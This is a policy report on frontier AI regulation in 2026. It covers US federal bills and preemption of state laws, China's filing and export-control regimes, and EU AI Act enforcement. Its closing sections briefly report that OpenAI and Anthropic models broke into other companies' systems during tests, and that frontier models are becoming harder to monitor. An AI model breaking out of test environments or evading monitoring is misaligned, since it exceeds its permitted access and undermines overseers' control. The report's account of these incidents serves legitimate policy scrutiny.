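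On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against US state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked for a draft federal law to replace them. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, since only Congress or a court can do that.

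It could still pressure US states. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that when the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law in 2026, the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it entirely. Colorado's legislators then moved to replace the law with a narrower one. The original law dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so the case is weak evidence of how SB 53 would fare in court.

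There is a good practical case for one national rule on catastrophic risk, because a model released in California is immediately available in Ohio, and three deadlines for reporting the same incident help nobody. But a federal law would replace state laws that already work, and it might be weaker, or a hostile administration might not enforce it. In June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

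### Four federal proposals

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption of state laws. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had helped persuade her. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the compromise would override state laws on developing AI for three years, but not those on using it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the draft's system of private verifiers, licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

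The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, grew out of that draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

Two developers wrote their own proposals. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the day Trump signed Order 14409. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress.

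| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | OpenAI's blueprint (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks models or developers | Private verifiers, twice a year | CAISI before release, and private assessors periodically | Private verifiers, continuously, at the largest developers | Private evaluators |
| Do the private checkers need approval? | Yes, a licence | Yes, a certificate | Yes, a licence | No, they certify themselves |
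| Who can block a model | Verifiers refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the attorney general | CAISI cannot | The commerce secretary, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court, if Commerce convinces it of such a risk |
| US state laws | Overrides those on AI development for three years | Overrides those on the same frontier risks | Overrides those on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Similar, and also stops US states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

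None of the four would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to that. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

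OpenAI's blueprint argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules for AI. Yet under its plan, CAISI would only test a model and recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release it. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and federal agencies could not use models that had skipped evaluation. Publication would put pressure on a developer that ignored a bad result, but one willing to accept the embarrassment could still release the model.

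If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but it also means that Congress or the White House could make the requirement ineffective by understaffing CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) also argues that the blueprint's main duties rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

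The FRONTIER Act would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge. Its duties increase with a developer's size, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
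- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed verifier, who can see its unredacted records at any time.

The reporting duty is wider than California's, because it covers unauthorised access to weights even if no one is hurt. But the size tests leave a gap. A laboratory that had raised and spent $20 billion but sold nothing would need neither a framework nor an audit, because it would have no revenue. If it also did not release its model, it would not have to publish a report.

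The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also allows the under secretary to raise the computing threshold but not to lower it. The under secretary must consider more efficient training methods when reviewing the threshold, although such methods are a reason to lower it.

A verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the probability and the size of the harm. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to an attack that killed 5,000 people. The expected loss would be five lives a year, and the developer of a model that sped up medical research could easily claim it would save more. Most existing company frameworks state no limit on acceptable risk, so this standard is an improvement. But the more useful a developer can make its model look, the more danger the verifier may accept.

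Verifiers have some reason to be strict. They must show that they are independent of the AI industry. They lose their licence if models they verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. The penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation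 per day.

### The June shutdown under these rules

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have needed to find that Fable 5 posed a present or impending risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Amazon's jailbreak probably fell well short of that. Anthropic could have argued that the model gave attackers no help they couldn't get elsewhere. Part of that argument might have failed, because the bill excludes only information available from sources "other than a foundation model", and Anthropic's evidence was that other AI models could do the same.

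The time limits would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days, because a provisional order could last 45. Anthropic would have benefited greatly from the duty to state conditions for lifting the order, because it spent much of June trying to learn which fix officials would accept.

Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders. In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason, the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models. An official could give that reason again and argue that the Act did not apply. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that Congress should hold export directives to the same standards as other AI rules. Without such a requirement, the bill would still let the government restrict models through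 an export directive, as it did in June.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft uses similar thresholds for death and damage but would make a model much harder to stop. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to evaluators. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

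Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, presents several critics' objections to the bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators who need no licence to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the court must consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but is not instructed to consider the harm of leaving it available. The Commerce Department could also never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

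The company had lost its models because of one government letter and its military business because of another, so it had good reason to want a judge involved. But the FRONTIER Act also provides court review, and it lets the secretary act first when the danger is imminent. If a model were already helping someone attack hospitals, waiting for a court to weigh a detailed petition could allow serious harm. The draft protects developers from a vindictive government, but it would also delay a competent government's response.

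Hashim thinks the draft handles company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy group, proposes creating a permanent agency by statute, with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, have third parties validate the results, and issue written findings. For an acute threat, it could carry out a review in 72 hours and impose a temporary order. It would then issue a full written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

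Rasser wants the remedy to fit the problem:

- A narrow jailbreak would require a patch and monitoring.
- Moderate help to people misusing the model would lead to conditions on release, narrower access and closer logging.
- A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass would bring temporary restrictions until the developer fixed them.
- An acute national-security threat would trigger an emergency order and a classified review.

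By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 jailbreak belonged on the lowest step, and the classifier the company built was roughly the right remedy. Officials who believed Mythos 5 was reaching the wrong foreign companies could have restricted access to that model and left Fable 5 running.

Nobody can test a frontier model thoroughly in 72 hours. Rasser replies that the agency would only have to check one specific claim against results it already had from the earlier review. That is plausible for a jailbreak like Amazon's, which other people could reproduce quickly, but less so for an ability that the first review missed.

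The more serious objection is that the large developers could capture the agency. They know the most about frontier models and would supply many of its experts, so they could shape its tests to suit themselves and burden newcomers. The White House could also press the agency to delay a company the administration disliked. Such pressure is a realistic concern for CAISI, because the commerce secretary can remove its head at any time.

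Rasser answers that the existing system is already captured, because in June officials acted on a competitor's private report without independent validation or a public record. He would protect the agency with fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, public findings, limits on moving between the agency and industry, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of company fees. Congress would also have to renew the agency's authority periodically.

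He is right that the June order was a bad way to make such a decision, but he goes too far in claiming that a statutory agency's risk of capture is "strictly less". The order affected two models for 18 days. A captured agency with a compulsory review could slow every new competitor for years, and its decisions would look far more legitimate. Competition between evaluators can also produce the lax audits that Bullock fears, unless the agency sets a firm minimum standard. A better argument for the agency is that outsiders can see its written findings and challenge the bad ones, which they cannot do when a decision is made in a phone call.

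The success of these measures may depend on funding. CAISI had about 30 staff when Rasser wrote in July, and he cites an estimate that equipping it properly would cost $84 million a year, which is more than eight times its current budget but very little compared with what developers spend.

The FRONTIER Act would adopt part of this design, including written findings, deadlines, court review and yearly reports by Congress's auditors on whether verifiers remain independent. But the commerce secretary would both appoint the under secretary who licenses the verifiers and issue the emergency orders. A secretary with a grudge could do less damage under the act than in June, mainly because of court review.

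### After the November elections

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led separate negotiations. Their plan would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also override state laws. In September, sources told Gold (2026) that it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). The senators had not published a text by mid-September. Punchbowl's sources later attributed a delay to Anthropic, which reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to block models, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*.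 That objection matches Anthropic's leaked draft.

In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). The article predicts that state laws will continue to differ but describes a federal standard as possible. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The Great American AI Act never went beyond a discussion draft, and the two companies' proposals need legislators to adopt them.

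The new majority will make it easier to pass strict duties for developers and harder to override state laws without imposing such duties. Trump wants pre-emption and can still veto a bill, so the bargain that Obernolte and Trahan struck may remain the most likely route to a federal law. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January, before the new Congress has had time to pass anything.

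## China's controls on AI, 2023 to 2026

Since August 2023, companies have had to file generative AI services with the Chinese government before offering them to the public in China. This gave Chinese officials a power over public chatbots similar to the power to block models that the US Congress was still debating three years later. "Return" is therefore a poor description of the state's role in Chinese AI in 2026. That year the government, which already controlled what models tell Chinese users, extended its control to research, the ownership of AI companies and the movement of technology abroad.

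"Return" does fit in a narrower sense. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as alternating between control and growth, depending on how confident the leadership feels about Chinese technology and the economy. The tightening of 2026 could be another swing towards control, but regulators kept their power to approve public AI services throughout the preceding period of growth.

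### Filing a public AI service

China's system for licensing generative AI grew out of its rules for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, traces it to an online portal where companies filed these algorithms. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI. The measures require companies to file any service that is open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes almost every general chatbot. A company that uses a model only internally, or offers it only abroad, does not have to file.

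The process has four main steps:

1. The company checks its training data and its model's answers against a government standard and writes a security assessment.
2. It submits the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions and the keywords it blocks. Officials can also test the service themselves.
3. The provincial office sends the application to the national CAC, which makes the final decision.
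4. The CAC publishes the service's name and filing number. An app that only builds on a model already on the list can use a simpler local registration.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national process, according to the CAC. Officials call the process a filing, but it works like a licence because a company cannot lawfully launch a covered service until the CAC accepts its filing.

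### Political content and dangerous abilities

The tests mainly concern the content of a model's output. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies control of information as a central aim of China's early rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. A national committee issued the standard for the generative AI filing in February 2024, and it later became a national standard. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight of the risks concern "core socialist values" and include calls to overthrow the socialist system or split the country, along with terrorism and obscenity. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

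CoinGeek reported that the standard also bars developers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes material "undermining national unity and social stability".

To test the model, a company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. Another set covers subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those questions, so it can't pass by refusing to discuss politics altogether.

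None of the 31 risks is specifically about a model's ability to hack or to help make a biological weapon. The standard tells developers to pay attention to malicious code, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that deceives people or copies itself, but it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers. Its scoring method would suit them poorly, because a 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable when the errors are about history, but one complete and correct answer about making a pathogen could be enough to cause a disaster.

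The filing also applies to a service, not to the model's weights. A company can use filters on questions and answers to help it pass, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The regime therefore gives the Chinese state strong control over chatbots at home but much weaker control over how people elsewhere use Chinese models.

### Frontier risks

Chinese officials have addressed frontier risks mostly through guidance. The national committee behind the filing standard published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of AI systems. It recommends countermeasures but does not bind developers. Conventus Law describes it as one of a rapid succession of Chinese measures on AI and data, many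 of which impose duties.

Legislators have been slower than regulators. A new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to stronger risk prevention and security supervision in AI. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that Article 20 sets no detailed duties for companies. It also notes that no official draft of a general AI law has appeared, although the legislature included such a law in its plans for 2025 and 2026.

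Chinese developers have also made voluntary commitments. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments to test their models for serious dangers and be open about their abilities and limits. In July 2025, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework, similar to those of American companies, with "red lines" for hacking, biological risks and loss of control. But by December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks under the Seoul commitments, and none was Chinese, so outsiders had even less to hold Chinese developers to than American ones.

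### The tightening of 2026

On 3 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial rules on the ethics of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Companies mostly review their own projects, but CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) reports that models able to influence public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems need an expert review organised by the authorities. A project that already has regulatory approval in its field can skip the expert review. The new rules apply earlier than the 2023 measures, which covered research only once it produced a public service.

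Another set of rules, on AI that imitates a human companion, took effect on 15 July. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a significant move beyond content control towards wider social risks. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would switch off custom agents in Doubao and Qwen by that date, and users would lose access to their old conversations, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). The rules have little to do with hacking or weapons, but the shutdowns are good evidence that large Chinese companies readily withdraw a product when a regulator tells them to change it.

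The Manus case showed that China's controls can reach a company that has moved abroad. Manus developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025. According to *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, by the journalist Rong Zhihui (荣, 2026), Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and within two weeks Chinese ministries were investigating. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks banned the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

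New rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. GMT Eight's *China's New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line on AI* (2026) concludes that Beijing now worries about technology, data and talent leaving the country, as well as capital. A start-up can still open an office in Singapore, but after the Manus case its founders and any foreign buyer have to expect that the Chinese government may reverse a sale.

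According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry had also led private talks since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. However, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* recounts that Chinese laboratory leaders told the Asia Society's researchers the government had not pressured them to close their models. Both accounts can be true, since officials can consult companies about a restriction without yet asking for it.

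### The October draft

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, covering models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power (商务部, 2026). Companies could not export a prohibited technology, but could apply for a licence to export a restricted one.

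| Area | Prohibited | Restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software flaws |
| Models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", and the core technology of the largest or most capable models |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure | Other agent technology above set performance levels |
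| Chips and clusters | None | Design of AI processors, and fast connections in large clusters |

"Core data" and "important data" are legal categories for information that affects national security or other major public interests. Core data is the more sensitive of the two. A model trained on either would fall under the controls regardless of its size.

For other models, Rong lists three criteria, any one of which is enough: training with at least 10^26 operations, at least two trillion parameters, or abilities among the top ten in the world. The computing threshold is the same as in President Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53. The parameter threshold can catch models that the computing threshold misses, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters but uses 60 billion of them at a time, and its developer trains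 it on 30 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, the training takes

6 × (6 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

which is about a ninth of the computing threshold, yet the model meets the parameter threshold exactly.

A developer knows how many parameters its model has, but whether the model ranks in the top ten depends on which ranking officials use and what competitors release. According to Rong, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

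The thresholds for agents are just as specific. They include breaking a task into at least 20 steps, coordinating at least 60 agents at once, and using at least 200 outside tools, with minimum success rates for each. These thresholds measure general ability, so an agent could pass them because it is good at routine tasks such as booking business trips, without being good at hacking.

### What the draft leaves out

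The exemptions matter as much as the list. The restrictions apply when technology moves from China to another country, according to the ministry, as quoted in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. Foreigners could therefore use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (the interface through which other software sends it requests). Installing the model on a customer's servers abroad would need a licence, but the ministry would grant one automatically in lower-risk cases, such as when the developer uses its own cloud.

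Under the Chinese draft, an engineer in Bangalore who sends a prompt to a model in Beijing would not be receiving a controlled export. In June the US government had required a licence for the same use of an American model. The Chinese approach is closer to the older idea of export control, because the model's weights do not leave China.

Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is also exempt. Rong concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would face no real restriction, while ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed, could not use this exemption.

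The list was still a draft in early December, but the announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until a final list is in force, exporters must register each listed technology on a ministry website before they transfer its ownership abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must also register exports already under way. Exporters must state on the form who the parties are, which country will receive the technology, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. The announcement does not mention a wait for approval. The ministry can extend the registration requirement to other situations by notice.

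Public comments closed on 15 November. Earlier revisions suggest that a final version could take a while. The ministry proposed controls on battery and gallium technology in January 2025. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that the ministry put them into force that July, after a consultation.

### Open weights that nobody can recall

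The export draft seems to conflict with China's support for open-weight models, which President Xi Jinping reaffirmed in July 2026 despite speculation that safety concerns would end it. Trivium China (2026) explains that cheap open models appeal to China because they are a rare chance to get the rest of the world to build on Chinese AI, particularly while the United States offers few alternatives. In the same month, China launched an international AI organisation with 29 founding signatories, aimed mainly at poorer countries. The draft would give the organisation's members easier access to technology.

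The ministry's solution is to exempt weights already online and require a licence for new restricted models, which developers would get automatically, almost as soon as they applied. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to state television, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad (*谭谈："中国AI禁令"是怎么回事*). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so the news was about technology transfer, not access to a service.

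The speed suggests that registration was not a serious obstacle for these two companies. But they are also the companies a state broadcaster would choose to reassure foreign customers. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account as promising that companies could carry on "as usual". Smaller developers without these two companies' connections may find registration harder.

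An automatic licence places little burden on developers, but it gives the state notice before they release a model's weights. Officials could later end automatic approval for a particular class of models without building a new system. Before October, the Chinese government had no general procedure that guaranteed it a chance to object before a release.

Yuyuan Tantian argues that openness improves safety, because testing a model costs far less than training one, and open weights let researchers everywhere look for dangers and build defences. This is a good argument for spreading the work of testing, but it is weaker for highly dangerous models, because a researcher who finds a problem in published weights cannot fix the copies that attackers already have.

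The draft does not settle how to treat a general model that is very good at hacking. It would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code but make it easy to publish general models. Anthropic's researchers attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general progress in coding and reasoning, so a Chinese model of similar strength could fall under both rules. Officials would then have to either apply the ban and end open release of China's best models, or limit it to specialised hacking tools and leave out the general models that are most capable of hacking.

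### Chinese and American control compared

| | China: filing of public services | China: draft export list | US: June export order | US: pre-release review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The CAC | The commerce ministry | The commerce secretary | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; formally, the developer decides on release |
| Legal basis | Published rules from seven agencies | Foreign trade law and technology export regulations | A 2018 export law, doubtful for hosted models | An executive order that asks for cooperation |
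| If a developer refuses | Officials can suspend the service | Penalties under trade law | Criminal and civil penalties | None in the order, but Commerce has threatened export controls |
| What outsiders can see | The rules and the approved services | The list, the exemptions and many thresholds | A letter that the press obtained | The order, but not the framework or the benchmark |

The Chinese export draft is more open than the American review framework in that anyone could read it and email the ministry an objection, whereas the White House briefed selected companies and published nothing. The draft also has a clearer legal basis. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026) reports the ministry's explanation that China's Foreign Trade Law allows it to publish and revise the list, which it has done several times since 2001.

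A Chinese developer has much less chance of contesting a decision once it is made. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases, and Legion LegalTech could at least bring its complaint about the June order to a judge. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and a company that depends on regulators for its next filing has a strong reason not to sue them. Companies instead try to influence rules before they are final. A lawyer who has represented Alibaba told The New York Times, in *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, that some influential technology companies had changed policies at the draft stage. Lawyers who took part in the talks on the export list gave Yuyuan Tantian a similar account and said they still wanted clearer guidance on how to apply it. Large companies can influence the rules this way, but the public can't see what they asked for.

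China and the United States also started with different concerns. The CAC's filing process covers what a model might tell Chinese citizens, while the NSA's benchmark measures what a model could do to a computer network. By late 2026 their concerns had moved closer together, since AI that finds software flaws is on the Chinese list and was the main reason the United States acted.

### Preventing misuse or protecting an advantage

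The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse. According to Xie and Huang, its spokesperson warned that AI for writing malicious code could help someone attack critical infrastructure or defence systems, and that it would endanger everyone if "non-state actors" got hold of it. The two hacking entries fit this explanation well. So does the exemption for hosted services, because the developer of a hosted service can monitor its users and cut them off.

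AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) instead links the draft to China's competition with the United States, and some Chinese commentators are open about this motive. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, described the update as a way of "preventing the outflow of core technologies" now that China exports technology as well as importing it. The ministry set a precedent in August 2020, when it restricted exports of the technology behind personalised recommendations three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. The restriction gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok to an American buyer.

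Much of the October list is easier to explain by rivalry than by concern about misuse. A place in the world's top ten and the number of tools an agent can use are both measures of competitive value. The registration duty also applies when a foreigner takes over the owner of a listed technology, as in the Manus case, and such takeovers have little to do with hacking.

China makes open release nearly automatic, even though American companies can download the weights too. The list protects what a download does not contain, such as unpublished training methods, chip designs and the company itself. This suggests that Beijing mainly wants to keep the ability to build leading models in Chinese hands while letting the models spread. Its concern about misuse is probably sincere for hacking tools, but that concern has not yet stopped China from exporting anything it wanted to. Officials will have to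 choose between spreading models and preventing misuse when a Chinese model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview first becomes a candidate for open-weight release.

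## Europe, Britain and countries that depend on foreign models

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the legal power to inspect general-purpose AI models, fine their developers and remove models from the European market. Nearly all the frontier developers subject to these powers are American or Chinese. Britain has some of the world's best model testers but no comparable law. The June shutdown affected users in the EU and Britain equally, because being able to regulate or test a foreign model doesn't enable a country to keep it running.

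### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. These companies must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk that a highly capable model could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's and, by Belfield's estimate, low enough to cover GPT-4.

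Under the text in RGPD's *Article 55*, developers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must also protect the models and their hardware from attack.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories write a safety framework, much like the ones companies already had, and give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on sale. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, so it must prove compliance another way and can expect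 more questions.

### What the AI Office can do

The Act gives the Commission three powers, each stronger than the last:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work.
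3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that refuses any of these requests risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at over €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

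*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation by the European Commission works. The Commission can ask for the weights, the servers that host the model and any access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see what the testers are doing. The British and American institutes have no right to insist on any of this. But a request for weights could conflict with American law, because sending a weights file to Brussels is much more clearly an export than answering a prompt, and the US Commerce Department could require a licence for it.

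The same regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. This is the closest European equivalent to the letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic in June. The Commission would need an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer had broken the Act, whereas Lutnick's letter did not depend on Anthropic having broken any rule. If the Commission then pursued a fine, the developer could see the documents behind its findings and would have at least 21 days to reply. Those rights begin only when the Commission issues its preliminary findings, so a developer could lose the European market before seeing the evidence, unless an EU court suspended the measure.

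Under the AI Act, a developer can release a model in the EU without a licence or prior approval, and the AI Office might not examine it until people have been using it for months.

### First use of the powers

In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed part of the EU's AI Act. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will now apply in 2027 and 2028. The EU kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

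The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

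OpenAI and Anthropic faced closer scrutiny because their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

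According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), in late November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. It had not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine. In an open letter, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to support all three if necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used, and that the EU needs the means to check these declarations.

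The AI Office may be too small to do that checking. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in its evaluation unit. A study that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With a few dozen people and more than 30 companies to question, the office will probably be able to examine only a handful of models properly.

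### Does the Act cover a model that escapes a test?

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this puts the break-ins outside the AI Office's authority, since they happened during tests. If the lawyers are right, the rules do not cover some of the most serious known incidents involving frontier models.

The exemption ends when a model goes on sale, so it is a poor defence for a developer testing a model that customers already use. Article 55 also requires developers to reduce risks from a model's "development", as well as its sale and use. According to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the Act did not apply.

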